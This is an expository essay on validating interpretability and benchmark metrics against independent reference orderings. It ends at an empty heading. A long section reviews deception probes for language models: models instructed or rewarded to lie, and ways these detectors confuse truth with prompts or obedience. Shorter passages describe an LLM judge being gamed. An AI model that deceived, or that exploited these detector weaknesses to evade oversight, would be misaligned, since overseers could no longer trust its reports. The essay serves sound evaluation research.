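# Validating interpretability and evaluation metrics against independent reference orderings

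## What a metric claims and what could check it

Researchers often want to know things about neural networks that they can't observe directly, such as whether a language model can reason, whether some part of it stands for a single concept, or whether an explanation of its behaviour is right. To measure these things they build metrics. A metric is any procedure that assigns a number to a model, a representation or an explanation, and its construct is the property that the number is meant to measure. Validating a metric means finding out whether it measures its construct. One method is to score items whose true order researchers already know from another source, and check whether the scores match that order. The known order is called a reference ordering, and it is independent if whoever fixed it did not use the metric or the metric's training data, judge or tuning.

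Comparing two interpretability tools shows the difficulty. Language models process text as activations, long lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer. Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers re-express the activations as features, each ideally representing one concept. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs the activations from a few features. A transcoder also uses a few features, but it reconstructs one model component's output from that component's input.

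Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, compared the interpretability of transcoder and sparse autoencoder (SAE) features on Pythia-160m, a small open language model. They gave a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, 40 text snippets that activate a feature and had it write a description. The same model then used the description to judge new examples. In one version of this task, called fuzzing, it judged whether the words highlighted in a text were the ones that had activated the feature. Transcoder features averaged 85.4 percent on fuzzing and SAE features 74.6 percent.

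In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) compared features from transcoders and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by reading the texts that activated them most. They shuffled 50 features of each kind from Pythia-410M and looked for a pattern in each feature's texts without knowing which kind it was. They found a pattern for 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features, a difference that chance could easily produce, and concluded that the two kinds were about equally interpretable.

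These results do not strictly contradict each other, since the models differ and the SAEs in the blind reading worked on a component's inputs rather than its outputs. But even if the setups had matched, the score would rank one set of features above the other, the human reading would put them level, and there would be no independent reference to show which was right. It is also unclear what that reference should count as interpretable. Of the interpretable SAE features in the blind reading, 16 fired on a single word or word-piece whatever the context, against 6 of the transcoder features. One person may call such a feature perfectly clear while another finds nothing in it worth interpreting.

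### The things that get scored

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides work on the insides of neural networks into two approaches. Reverse engineering breaks a network into parts, describes what each part does, and tests the descriptions. Concept-based interpretability starts with a concept and looks for the parts that correspond to it.

SAEs belong to reverse engineering. In the standard form, an SAE turns an activation vector x into a much longer vector of features, h = ReLU(Wx + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and then rebuilds the original as x̂ = Vh + c. Training minimises

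‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second penalises activity in h, so that few features are active at once, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Neither term measures interpretability. Researchers hope that sparse features will be interpretable, but they need a separate metric to check.

The usual metric is the auto-interpretability score. A language model describes a feature from examples, then predicts whether the feature is active in each of M texts it has not seen. The score is the share of correct predictions. A high score shows that some description lets a language model predict the feature's activity. The question for validation is whether that amounts to interpretability.

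Concept-based work typically uses probes, small classifiers that researchers train on a model's activations to predict a property, such as the grammatical number of a noun. A probe's accuracy shows that the activations carry information about the property, but not that the model uses it. Sharkey and colleagues list this gap between correlation and cause among the field's open problems.

A benchmark scores a whole model from the outside, using a dataset and a rule for marking the answers. GSM8K, for example, consists of grade-school mathematics problems, and an answer is correct if it exactly matches the right number. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) describes the construct as multi-step mathematical reasoning. Researchers can apply any of these metrics to a checkpoint, a copy of a model's weights saved at a known point in training, and a series of checkpoints lets them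 score the same model at many stages.

### The vocabulary of validity

Cronbach and Meehl (1955) addressed this problem for psychology in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. They defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance", and argued that construct validation is necessary whenever no available criterion adequately defines the quality being measured. If "people" is replaced with "models", the definition covers interpretability, reasoning and harmlessness reasonably well.

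**Reliability** is the repeatability of a score. Classical test theory splits an observed score into a true score and an error, and defines reliability as the fraction of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores. A true score is the average one would get from endless repetition, so a metric can be perfectly reliable and still measure the wrong thing. Reliability can also depend on small details. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compares its rankings of models with those of HELM, an older collection of benchmark results. The average rank correlation was 0.74 on ten benchmarks, but 0.25 on four others where the model had to write out a label in exactly the right form, probably because HELM's prompts included worked examples and the paper's did not. Both figures are rough because only three models appear in both collections.

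**Criterion validity** is agreement with an outside measure that people care about for its own sake. One such measure for SAEs is steering, in which a researcher adds a feature's direction to the activations while the model writes and checks whether the text moves towards the concept and stays fluent. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three language models and found a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of about 0.30 between auto-interpretability and steering scores. Leaving ties aside, the SAE with the higher interpretability score also steered better in about 65 pairs out of 100. The agreement was clearest among the sparsest SAEs and vanished when the researchers kept only the features that steer best. These results suggest that the score is a poor guide for choosing SAEs for steering. They are much weaker evidence that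 it fails to measure interpretability, because a feature could be easy to understand and still have little influence on what the model writes.

A metric has **known-groups validity** if it separates groups that ought to differ. Cronbach and Meehl's example is a scale of attitude towards the church, which Thurstone and Chave tested on church members and people who did not attend. Churchgoing is not the same as the attitude, but finding no difference between the groups would have cast serious doubt on the scale. The scale should not match churchgoing too closely either, since some people go to church reluctantly. The same check works with several ordered groups, as in Cronbach and Meehl's imagined test of anxiety-proneness, whose average score falls across four diagnosed groups in the order theory predicts. In interpretability, the most obvious known groups are a trained network and the same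 network with random weights. *Measurement Validity* (2026), a methods specification published without named authors, requires this comparison for claims about circuits, the sets of components that carry out a task inside a model.

**Convergent validity** is agreement between different methods of measuring the same construct, and **discriminant validity** is weaker agreement with measures of other constructs. Campbell and Fiske introduced both terms in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959). They placed reliability and validity on one continuum because the independence of two methods is a matter of degree. Agreement between very similar methods shows reliability, and agreement between very different methods shows validity. Their classic example of failure is a test of social intelligence from the 1930s. Its subtests on memory, comprehension and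 vocabulary correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31. Each correlated at least as well, at 0.31 to 0.48, with the same type of subtest from a test of general mental alertness, so there was little evidence that the test measured a distinct social intelligence.

Desai and colleagues ran a similar analysis on 53 models and 56 AI benchmarks. BBQ is a set of questions about social stereotypes, and developers often report its accuracy score as their only measure of bias. Model rankings on that score followed rankings on reasoning benchmarks more closely than rankings on other bias benchmarks. In one BBQ item, Maria and John often go to the gym, the question is which of them is strong, and the correct answer is "not answerable". A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly, which may explain why the score tracks reasoning. Across a wider group of benchmarks,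 a shared scoring format predicted agreement better than a shared construct did. However, benchmarks for refusal of harmful requests and benchmarks for excessive refusal were distinct, and ranked models in nearly opposite orders, as their designers intended.

Such correlations are limited evidence that a benchmark is valid. Desai and colleagues say that few benchmarks, if any, can be compared with a validated standard, so two that agree may share a fault, and when two disagree, it is unclear which is wrong. They also did not control for general ability, which raises a strong model's scores on almost every benchmark. A better check would use a fact about the scored items that does not come from another metric whose validity is uncertain.

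### Why an order is easier to know than a value

The facts that could check a metric are usually about order. For example, if a researcher replaces the key terms in an accurate description of a feature with unrelated ones, the new description is clearly worse than the original, even though there are no absolute units for how interpretable either one is.

Temperature measurement began in the same way, as Cronbach and Meehl point out. People knew that some things felt hotter than others before they had a thermometer. They came to trust the mercury column because it roughly agreed with touch, then because it behaved more regularly than touch did, and finally because a physical theory explained why mercury expands with heat. By then nobody would have used touch to correct a thermometer. The reference can therefore be cruder than the metric, as long as it gets the comparisons in the test right.

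A metric can put items in the right order without being a calibrated scale. Suppose three checkpoints, from early to late, score 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6. Squaring the scores gives 0.01, 0.16 and 0.36. The order is the same, but the larger jump is now in the second interval instead of the first. Both versions pass the test, yet they support opposite accounts of when the model improved most. Passing can therefore justify saying that one item has more of the construct than another, but not "twice as much", "progress is slowing", "anything above 0.8 is safe", or comparisons far outside the range of the items tested.

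Researchers draw reference orderings from six sources, and each needs an assumption to get from the order to the construct.

| Source of the ordering | Typical items | Assumption that links the order to the construct |
|---|---|---|
| Training progress | Early and late checkpoints of one model | The construct rises, or falls, steadily during training |
| Release order | Older and newer models | Developers' later models have more of the construct |
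| Trained against random | A trained network and a copy with random weights | Training produces the construct, and architecture alone does not |
| Construction | An intact explanation and versions that a researcher has damaged | The damage lowers the construct and leaves other influences on the score alone |
| Controlled alteration of a model | Models that received more or less training in a planted behaviour | A larger dose leaves the model with more of the construct |
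| Human judgement or behaviour | Items that people have ranked, or that differ in what the model does | The judges can perceive the construct, or the behaviour depends on it |

Some of these assumptions are safer than others. Dates and checkpoint numbers are very easy to collect, and no metric can have influenced them, but nearly everything about a model changes between an early checkpoint and a late one. A metric that responded only to fluency would probably rise too. An ordering that an experimenter creates deliberately takes more work but has a better-defined cause. Cronbach and Meehl cite a precedent from Porteus, who found that patients did worse on his maze test after brain surgery but no worse on ordinary verbal tests. He took this as evidence that the maze was the better measure of planfulness. The verbal tests matter because a general decline after surgery would have lowered those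 scores too. Human judgement is closest to what most people mean by "interpretable", but a language-model judge trained on human writing may share human raters' blind spots.

Passing any test in the table is therefore little evidence that a metric measures its target if a metric that does not measure it would also have passed. This is the case when a crude substitute, such as model size or text length, would have produced the same order. It is also the case when the reference depends on the metric, because agreement was then likely from the start.

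### How often authors check

Bean and colleagues give the best available count of how many benchmark papers offer evidence of validity. They narrowed 46,114 conference papers from 2018 to 2024 to 445 that introduced a language-model benchmark, and had 29 experts code them. In 53.4 percent, the experts found some evidence that the benchmark measures what its authors say it does. Even a suggestion that the design captures users' intentions better than earlier ones could count as evidence. Of the 445 papers, 35.2 percent compared their results with those of similar benchmarks, and 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

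The review's detailed coding shows that only 23 papers compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting. The review reports a headline figure of 31.2 percent because it also counts 119 papers whose benchmark the reviewers considered realistic in itself. A realistic task is a good design feature, but using one doesn't test the scores.

These percentages contain some error. Two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed moderately, with an average kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The sample also excludes benchmarks that companies publish without peer review. The coding scheme has no question about known orderings, so the review doesn't show how many authors ever scored a set of models whose true order they already knew.

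## When a validation is circular

You can't test a thermometer without objects of known temperature, and you need a thermometer to find their temperature. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, calls this the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means "to do with laws") in his book *Inventing Temperature* (2004). NYU's lecture notes on the book, also titled *Inventing Temperature*, break the problem into four steps. We want to measure a quantity X. We can't observe X, so we infer it from an observable quantity Y, such as the height of a column of mercury. The inference needs a law, X = f(Y). But to find f by experiment, we would have to compare values of Y with values of X, which we don't have.

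The choice of f mattered because thermometers filled with different liquids gave different readings. When a mercury thermometer read 50 degrees, an alcohol one read 44 and a water one 26. In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to determine which liquid was most accurate by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions and calculating the resulting temperature. At a calculated 40 degrees, mercury read 38.6, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2, so he favoured mercury. His calculation assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at every temperature. John Dalton later denied this, and testing it would have required a reliable thermometer.

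In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault tested thermometers without assuming that any type was accurate. He reasoned that if one type gives true temperatures, all thermometers of that type must at least agree with each other. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When an air thermometer showed 350 degrees, a mercury thermometer showed 354 if it was made of ordinary glass and 360.5 if it was made of crystal. Air thermometers filled to different densities agreed to within 0.3 degrees up to about 340. The test could count against mercury, but it couldn't prove that air thermometers were right. A thermometer containing another gas differed from the air thermometer by almost 3 degrees at around 320.

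Chang calls his general answer epistemic iteration. People start from a standard they have some reason to distrust, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the original. One example in the NYU notes is the move from touch to thermoscopes, which showed warmer and colder without numbers, and then to thermometers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* calls this circularity harmless because each round improves the fit between instruments and theory.

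Some shared history between the reference and the metric is therefore acceptable. Circularity damages a validation when the reference depends on the metric in a way that made agreement certain or likely before anyone ran the test.

### Labels computed from the metric's own inputs

Medicine has an unusually clear example. Many researchers have trained models to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, a patient has sepsis if an infection changes their SOFA score, which adds up points for failure in six organ systems, by at least two points. Thresholds on clinical measurements determine the points for each organ system. The liver's points depend only on the level of bilirubin, a substance in the blood: 0 points up to 1.2, 1 point up to 1.9, 2 up to 5.9, 3 up to 11.9, and 4 above that.

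In *False perfection in machine prediction* (2021), a model fitted to liver scores reproduced the step function that defines those scores from bilirubin measurements. Riezler and Hagmann explain in *Validity* that the model looks nearly perfect on test patients but has only recovered a rule that doctors wrote themselves. It ignores every other measurement and fails in a hospital that hasn't measured bilirubin. They cite a review of 22 studies of sepsis prediction, all but one of which computed their labels from such rules. That count doesn't show how many of the 21 also gave their models the defining measurements, though they could have.

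Riezler and Hagmann also propose detecting the problem by fitting a simple, readable model to the suspect model's predictions and looking for the smallest set of inputs that fully explains them. In one case, a network ranked patents by relevance to a query. The relevance labels came from citations between patents, and the network's inputs included indicators for those same citations. Three citation indicators fully explained the network's output, and two measures of text similarity added nothing.

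An interpretability metric would have the same fault if its formula rewarded sparse features and a researcher validated it on SAEs ordered by sparsity. The obvious fix is to keep the inputs separate from the data used to assign the labels. *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling* (2023) gives an alternative for sepsis, which is to forecast future measurements and then apply the sepsis definition to the forecast. Predicting a later label directly from earlier measurements is riskier, because a patient's bilirubin today resembles yesterday's, especially if someone filled a gap in the records with the last known value. *Leveraging Implicit Expert Knowledge for Non-Circular Machine Learning in Sepsis Prediction* (2019) replaces the definition with clinicians' judgement of who had sepsis.

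### Orderings that helped to choose the metric

Collecting more patients would not have exposed the sepsis problem, since the same rule would have labelled them. Fresh data do expose another form of circularity, which neuroscientists call double dipping. It means selecting part of a dataset because of how it looks and then testing the selection on the same data. The term is closely associated with a 2009 paper by Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues.

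*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives an example in which a treatment has no overall effect on a group of neurons. When researchers split the neurons by their activity before the treatment, the quiet ones seem to have become more active, because some of them only looked quiet due to noise in the first measurement and would have measured higher the second time anyway. Researchers sometimes make such circular choices openly, as in a study quoted in *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* that reported choosing its time windows after inspecting the differences between conditions. More often, researchers go back and forth between plots and tests for months and lose track of which came first.

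People who design metrics have many choices, including the prompt, model layer, threshold and averaging method. Suppose a researcher validates a metric by checking whether it puts five checkpoints in the right order. There are 120 possible orders, so a metric that produces random scores has a 1 in 120 chance of getting the order right. If the researcher tries 100 unrelated versions of such a metric, there is about a 57 percent chance that at least one succeeds. Real versions of a metric resemble each other, which lowers this chance, but a researcher may also try more than 100. In *Construct Validity*, Dell and Rambachan (2026) worry about the same problem in economics, where AI has made it easy to generate alternative measures of a concept and search among them.

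The same caution applies to benchmarks whose designers kept the tasks on which scores rose steadily during training, because a steady rise on those runs is no longer evidence for the benchmark. Choosing the metric on some orderings and testing it on others avoids this problem.

*Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* distinguishes circular analyses of noise, such as double dipping, from circular analyses of knowledge, which rediscover what a field already knew. Both are easy to overlook, but new data can fix only the first kind. Sepsis prediction is an example of the second kind.

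### Judges and labels from related models

For search engines, ranking results and marking them are nearly the same task. Thomas, Craswell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval* that both estimate how good a result is for a particular searcher. Marking is useful only if it comes closer to what the searcher wants than the ranking does. It used to, because people did the marking and could take days over it. Now language models often do it, and a search system can use the same model to rank results.

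In 2024, TREC, a long-running series of shared evaluations of search systems, used a language-model judge called UMBRELA in one of its competitions. Clarke and Dietz knew this and submitted a system that re-ordered its results according to UMBRELA's output, and it scored well. Thomas and colleagues say a perfect score should be possible with less randomness in the judge and more information about the procedure, regardless of what searchers thought of the results.

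The dependence is harder to see when the judge and the labels come from different but related models. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions and each is right 80 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, they agree on 68 percent of questions (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they make the same errors, they agree on every question, even though both are wrong on 20 percent. Related models can therefore agree often because they share errors. Auto-interpretability scores can have this problem. Paulo and colleagues' comparison of transcoders and SAEs used one Llama model both to write the descriptions and to judge examples against them. If another Llama model supplied the reference for which features are interpretable, agreement might partly reflect biases the two models share.

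Thomas and colleagues don't think banning language models as judges would help, since human judges also have biases and the same expert could both produce the results and judge them. They recommend comparing every judge, human or machine, with "gold" labels from people who know the topic and actually had the question. In earlier work they cite, a language model agreed with gold labels more often than hired human judges did. Gold labels are expensive, so they will usually cover only a small sample, but that can be enough to show that a judge is unreliable.

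### Instruments with no outside check

Research on circuits can be circular even when it uses no labels. A researcher might search a model for the components whose removal most damages subject–verb agreement, name them "the agreement circuit", and then show that removing them damages agreement. The search picked the components for that effect, so the demonstration could hardly fail. *Dependency Order*, a methods guide from Mechanistic Validity, lists this as a "circular construct" because the name comes from what the instruments found, with no independent definition that the circuit could fail to fit. The guide recommends writing the definition before choosing the instruments and stating a numerical result that would count against the claim. The evidence would also have to include something the search didn't use, such as a prediction about which new sentences the model will get wrong with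 one particular component switched off.

Validation can also be circular when several metrics are checked only against each other. In the eighteenth century, the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of furnaces by how much pieces of clay shrank in them. His critics preferred other methods, such as timing how long a hot object took to cool or measuring the expansion of air. Chang concludes in the NYU notes that the critics' standards were as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was that they agreed with each other.

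That agreement was still some evidence by Campbell and Fiske's reasoning, because cooling and expansion work on different principles. It would have been much weaker evidence if the methods had shared a component. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a relevance metric that agrees with users' clicks. Both may simply respond to search terms in a page's title, and so be wrong in the same way. Two auto-interpretability scores could have a similar blind spot if both relied only on the texts that activate a feature most strongly. Dell and Rambachan accept that validation "cannot recurse forever", and ask that at least some of the measures be well established and constructed by a different method.

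### Deception probes

Researchers want to use probes to detect when a language model is deceiving someone. Training such a probe requires labelled examples, and the easiest way to get them is to tell a model to be dishonest. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) uses 306 pairs in which the same true fact follows an instruction to speak as an honest person or as a dishonest one. One of the "dishonest" examples states that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, so the label records the instruction rather than whether the statement is true. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) uses 57 pairs of honest and dishonest system prompts, which are instructions given to a model before a conversation begins. A probe that detects only the instruction to deceive will pass the test if the test examples come from prompts of the same kind.

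Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, works out how closely the two possible labels match. Let d_h be the rate at which the model lies when told to be honest, and d_d the rate when told to be deceptive. If there are equally many examples of each, "the instruction was deceptive" and "the model lied" agree on a fraction

½[(1 − d_h) + d_d]

of them. A model that lies 5 percent of the time under the honest instruction and 60 percent under the deceptive one gives 0.775. A model that always does as it is told gives 1, and then the data can't show which of the two the probe has learned. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

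Jayabahu demonstrates this with a game. A prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained on ally conversations could be following either. He rewarded Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, until it lied to rivals on every trial. He measured probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing and 0 is exactly backwards. On rival conversations, the ally-trained probe scored 0.006 for the true bit.

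The first probe's score of 0.006 for truth does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth, because a probe trained on both ally and rival conversations scored 1.000 on the same activations. The prescribed answer to a rival is always the opposite of the truth, so a score of 0.006 for truth is also a score of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. However, the second probe had twice as many training examples, and since the prompt states the bit, it may only have found a copy. In another experiment, two probes both scored perfectly on held-out ally conversations but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival conversations, so the usual check on held-out data could not have distinguished them.

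Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found similar problems in probes from earlier work. They had three language models answer factual questions, sometimes as a helpful assistant and sometimes as a character who denies the facts, such as a flat-earther. Most of the probes separated true answers from false ones fairly well. However, every false answer followed a character prompt and every true one followed the assistant prompt, so a classifier that read only the prompts would have been perfect. The researchers then put both answers after the same character prompt. These were the results for three of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B:

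| How the probe's developers trained it | AUROC, different prompts | AUROC, same prompt |
|---|---|---|
| True facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| Answers to the follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| True and false answers to identical prompts | 0.906 | 0.901 |

The probe in the last row held up, as expected, because the prompt reveals nothing in its training data. But it scored 0.032 on a test where the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it, apparently because it had learned to associate truth with obedience. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe partly on examples where the instruction demands a wrong answer. It scored 0.976 with the shared prompt and 1.000 on the formatting test, though they note that the second score is unsurprising because they designed the training data to separate truth from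 obedience. There are probably other confusions that nobody has identified. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three of their tests for specific confusions almost perfectly but still scored 0.171 with the shared prompt.

Labels can instead come from what a model does. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) gives models an incentive to deceive without telling them to, and a language-model judge labels the responses. The labels then depend on the judge instead of the instruction. *AgentDecept* (2026) tests probes against judged deception by AI agents and reports an AUROC of 0.979 for falsification, but with the threshold set to flag 1 percent of neutral turns, the probe caught only 18.9 percent of the runs with falsification. The probe also used activations from GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed transcripts of a Gemini agent, so it can pick up signs of falsification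 in the text but has no access to Gemini's internals.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that better labels won't be easy to find. They focus on strategic deception, a systematic attempt to cause a false belief to achieve something, and think researchers lack examples they can confidently label. A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice is probably acting on reflex. A model may also be playing a part. In one benchmark scenario, a Secret Service agent guarding a facility must tell the President whether there has been a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied that there had been one, but it also described the agent's posture and steady voice, as if writing fiction. The benchmark would count this as dishonest. Prompts can also change what a model believes. When a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, another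 company's model, it was very hard to convince it otherwise, and a model that believes it is Qwen isn't lying when it says so.

Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the problem. One is to take labels from the reasoning a model writes before answering. The label is usually clear when the model states an intention to deceive. But deception that the model never mentions is labelled honest, so the test can't show whether a detector picks up deception itself or only mentions of it. Another is to detect known falsehoods instead of deceptive intent. These are easier to produce, although researchers still have to establish what the model believes. Smith and colleagues don't claim that existing detectors would fail on strategic deception. Detectors trained on simple cases might generalise to it, but nobody can yet test whether they do.

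That argument is strongest against the most ambitious construct. Von Klinski and colleagues chose a narrower one, contradiction of what the model consistently says as a helpful assistant. They could label it without deciding whether a character in a role-play has intentions. A probe validated this way can be called a detector of such contradictions, which is useful in itself, but not yet a detector of deception.

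### Repairs

Researchers should write down the ordering and the direction in which the metric ought to move before they compute any scores. The direction is easy to overlook. Von Klinski and colleagues describe a probe built from a model's "yes" and "no" to the question "Are you being deceptive?" Its developers chose the direction from their results, and it was the opposite of what the wording would suggest. The probe scored 0.196 on the role-play answers, and would have scored 0.804 with the direction reversed. If researchers may choose the direction after seeing the scores, no probe can score below 0.5, and one that gets the ordering completely wrong will appear to succeed.

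Researchers should also hold out whole orderings. Neighbouring checkpoints from one training run are nearly identical, so tuning a metric on the odd-numbered ones and testing it on the even-numbered ones is a weak test. Testing on a separate run is better, and testing on a different family of models is better still.

Whoever assigns the scores should be blind to the order, with model names, dates and checkpoint numbers removed and the items shuffled, as Dunefsky and colleagues did before reading the texts for their features. A language-model judge should be blinded too, because a system prompt or a passage where a model introduces itself can reveal the order. Blinding does not solve the sepsis problem, where the connection is in the formula.

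A circular validation needs a different kind of reference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses using a mercury thermometer to test whether objects expand when they get hotter. This seems circular because the thermometer itself relies on expansion. The experimenter can avoid the circularity by first checking the mercury thermometer against a constant-volume gas thermometer, which doesn't rely on expansion. For a deception probe, the equivalent is a set of examples in which truth, obedience and the prompt conflict.

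### How much dependence a test can bear

Some dependence will usually remain, and that alone is not a reason to reject a test. Regnault used mercury thermometers inside his air thermometer to measure the temperature of the air in its thin tubes, even though he had discredited them himself. The NYU notes give Chang's reasons for allowing this. The tubes held little air, so an error there would barely affect the result. They were also at fairly low temperatures, where mercury and air thermometers agree well. Finally, Regnault was testing whether the final readings of different air thermometers matched, and using mercury thermometers inside them did nothing to guarantee that they would.

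A researcher can make a similar estimate for a metric by scoring only the part it shares with the labels. If a judge and the labels are both based partly on the prompt, the researcher can test how well the prompt alone recovers the ordering. In the role-play data with different prompts, it recovers the ordering perfectly, so a probe's high score there is almost worthless as evidence that the probe tracks truth. If the shared part did no better than guessing and the metric recovered nearly every comparison, the dependence could not explain the result. The labels in that dataset are an example of tolerable dependence, because although Llama 3.3 70B judged all the responses, including its own, the questions had known answers and the first author checked the retained examples by hand.

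Failing a circular validation is informative even though passing one isn't. A probe that can't recognise deception on the kind of prompt it was trained on has failed a test that favoured it, so there is little reason to expect it to do better on other kinds of prompt.

Chang's successive correction needs a starting point, though. Temperature measurement could start from touch, and interpretability metrics can start from deliberately damaged descriptions. If Smith and colleagues are right, researchers still lack a set of clear cases to start from for strategic deception.

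## How much agreement with an ordering is evidence

A metric's scores rarely match an independent reference ordering exactly, even when the researcher has written down which way the metric should move. An exact match can also happen by luck. The researcher therefore needs a measure of agreement and some idea of how often a metric that doesn't measure its construct would agree just as well.

### Counting agreement

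The two usual measures are rank correlations, which compare orders and ignore the sizes of the scores. Suppose a metric gives five checkpoints, from early to late, the scores 0.2, 0.5, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. The second and third are the wrong way round, so the ranks are 1, 3, 2, 4, 5. Spearman's rho uses d, the difference between an item's rank in the metric and its rank in the reference:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

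Two items are each one place off, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Kendall's tau counts pairs instead. If C pairs have the same order in both rankings and D pairs have opposite orders,

τ = (C − D) / [n(n − 1)/2]

Five items make ten pairs, of which nine are right and one is wrong, so τ = 0.8. Both coefficients run from 1 for perfect agreement to −1 for a perfect reversal, but they weight large mistakes differently. If the metric had ordered the first four checkpoints correctly but ranked the last one lowest instead of highest, four of the ten pairs would be wrong. That gives τ = 0.2 but ρ = 0, because ρ squares each checkpoint's distance from its correct rank and the last checkpoint is four places off.

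If the scores are unrelated to the reference, all n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 possible orders of n items are equally likely. One order matches the reference exactly, and n − 1 differ from it by a single swap of adjacent items, so the chances of these two results are 1/n! and (n − 1)/n!.

| Stages | Possible orders | Chance of a perfect order | Chance of one adjacent swap or better | Perfect orders expected among 20 worthless metrics |
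|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 0.167 | 0.500 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 24 | 0.042 | 0.167 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 120 | 0.008 | 0.042 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 720 | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.03 |

The two columns of chances are one-sided p-values, so they apply only if the researcher predicted the direction. The p-values double if a reversed order would also have counted as a success.

With only four stages, the probability of a perfect order by chance is 1/24, which just passes the usual 0.05 threshold. An order with a single swap misses the threshold by a wide margin. Among 20 worthless metrics, about 0.8 on average will put the stages in perfect order. A common correction divides the threshold by the number of metrics tried, which gives 0.0025 here. No result on four or five stages is that improbable, so screening 20 metrics requires at least six stages.

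### Quantities that drift

These p-values assume that every order was equally likely beforehand. That is reasonable for scores that vary at random from one item to the next, but not for checkpoints of one training run, because each checkpoint develops from the one before it and almost everything about the network drifts during training. A quantity that drifts steadily can produce only two orders, the right one and its reverse, so it passes about half the time even if it has no connection with the construct.

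Half may even be too low an estimate of how often a steadily drifting quantity passes, because researchers tend to propose metrics that they expect to rise as a model improves. Saving more checkpoints doesn't make the test harder for such a quantity. With ten checkpoints, the nominal p-value for a perfect order is 1 in 3.6 million, but the drifting quantity still passes half the time.

*TopoGeoScore* (2026) uses the geometry of a network's representations to choose among checkpoints. Within one run, every geometric metric the paper plots against accuracy on test data from a different year has a Spearman correlation of about 0.97 to 0.98 with that accuracy. The paper takes this as a sign that the metrics track "training progress and model quality", but a correlation within one run can't separate the two. Because all the metrics do about equally well, the result also gives no reason to prefer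 one to another.

Statisticians have known about this problem for a century. Yule (1926), in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, compared the share of marriages that took place in the Church of England with the death rate for each year from 1866 to 1911. Both fell, and their correlation was 0.9512. By the usual formula, the correlation of 46 unrelated pairs has a standard error of 0.147, which puts this result more than six standard errors from zero and makes the odds against chance many millions to one. Yule thought the correlation was meaningless, rather than a sign that scientific progress had caused both trends, and would disappear over a much longer period.

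The formula fails because it treats each year's figure as an independent draw, when each is close to the previous year's. Yule illustrated this with two sine waves a quarter of a period apart. Over a full period their correlation is zero. Over a very short stretch each wave is nearly a straight line, so the correlation is either +1 or −1, equally often, and almost never in between. As he lengthened the stretch, up to nine-tenths of a period, the most extreme correlations moved closer to zero, but the values furthest from the true value of zero were still the most common.

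In *Yule's "Nonsense Correlation" Solved!*, Ernst, Shepp and Wyner studied random walks, in which each step adds a new random number to the previous total. They simulated pairs of independent walks of 10,000 steps, and the middle 95 percent of the correlations ranged from −0.83 to 0.83. They also proved that the standard deviation of the correlation is nearly 0.5 for the continuous version of the problem, so taking more steps does not shrink the spread towards zero. They recount that in regressions between such series, the usual test statistics grow with the length of the series, which makes a meaningless relationship look more significant.

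Repeating the training run helps only if the drift is random. If an irrelevant quantity were equally likely to rise or fall in each run, the chance of it rising in all of ten runs would be 1 in 1,024. But much of the drift comes from the training procedure and will recur every time. *Why Does Train-Validation Separation Emerge?* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, sensibly computes its correlations within each run and counts runs, rather than checkpoints, as independent observations. It notes that if all 90 of 90 runs had positive correlations, the 95 percent interval for the true share of positive runs would start above 96 percent. That would be strong evidence that the correlation is repeatable, but a quantity that rose only because of the learning-rate schedule would be just as repeatable.

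### Rival orderings and partial correlation

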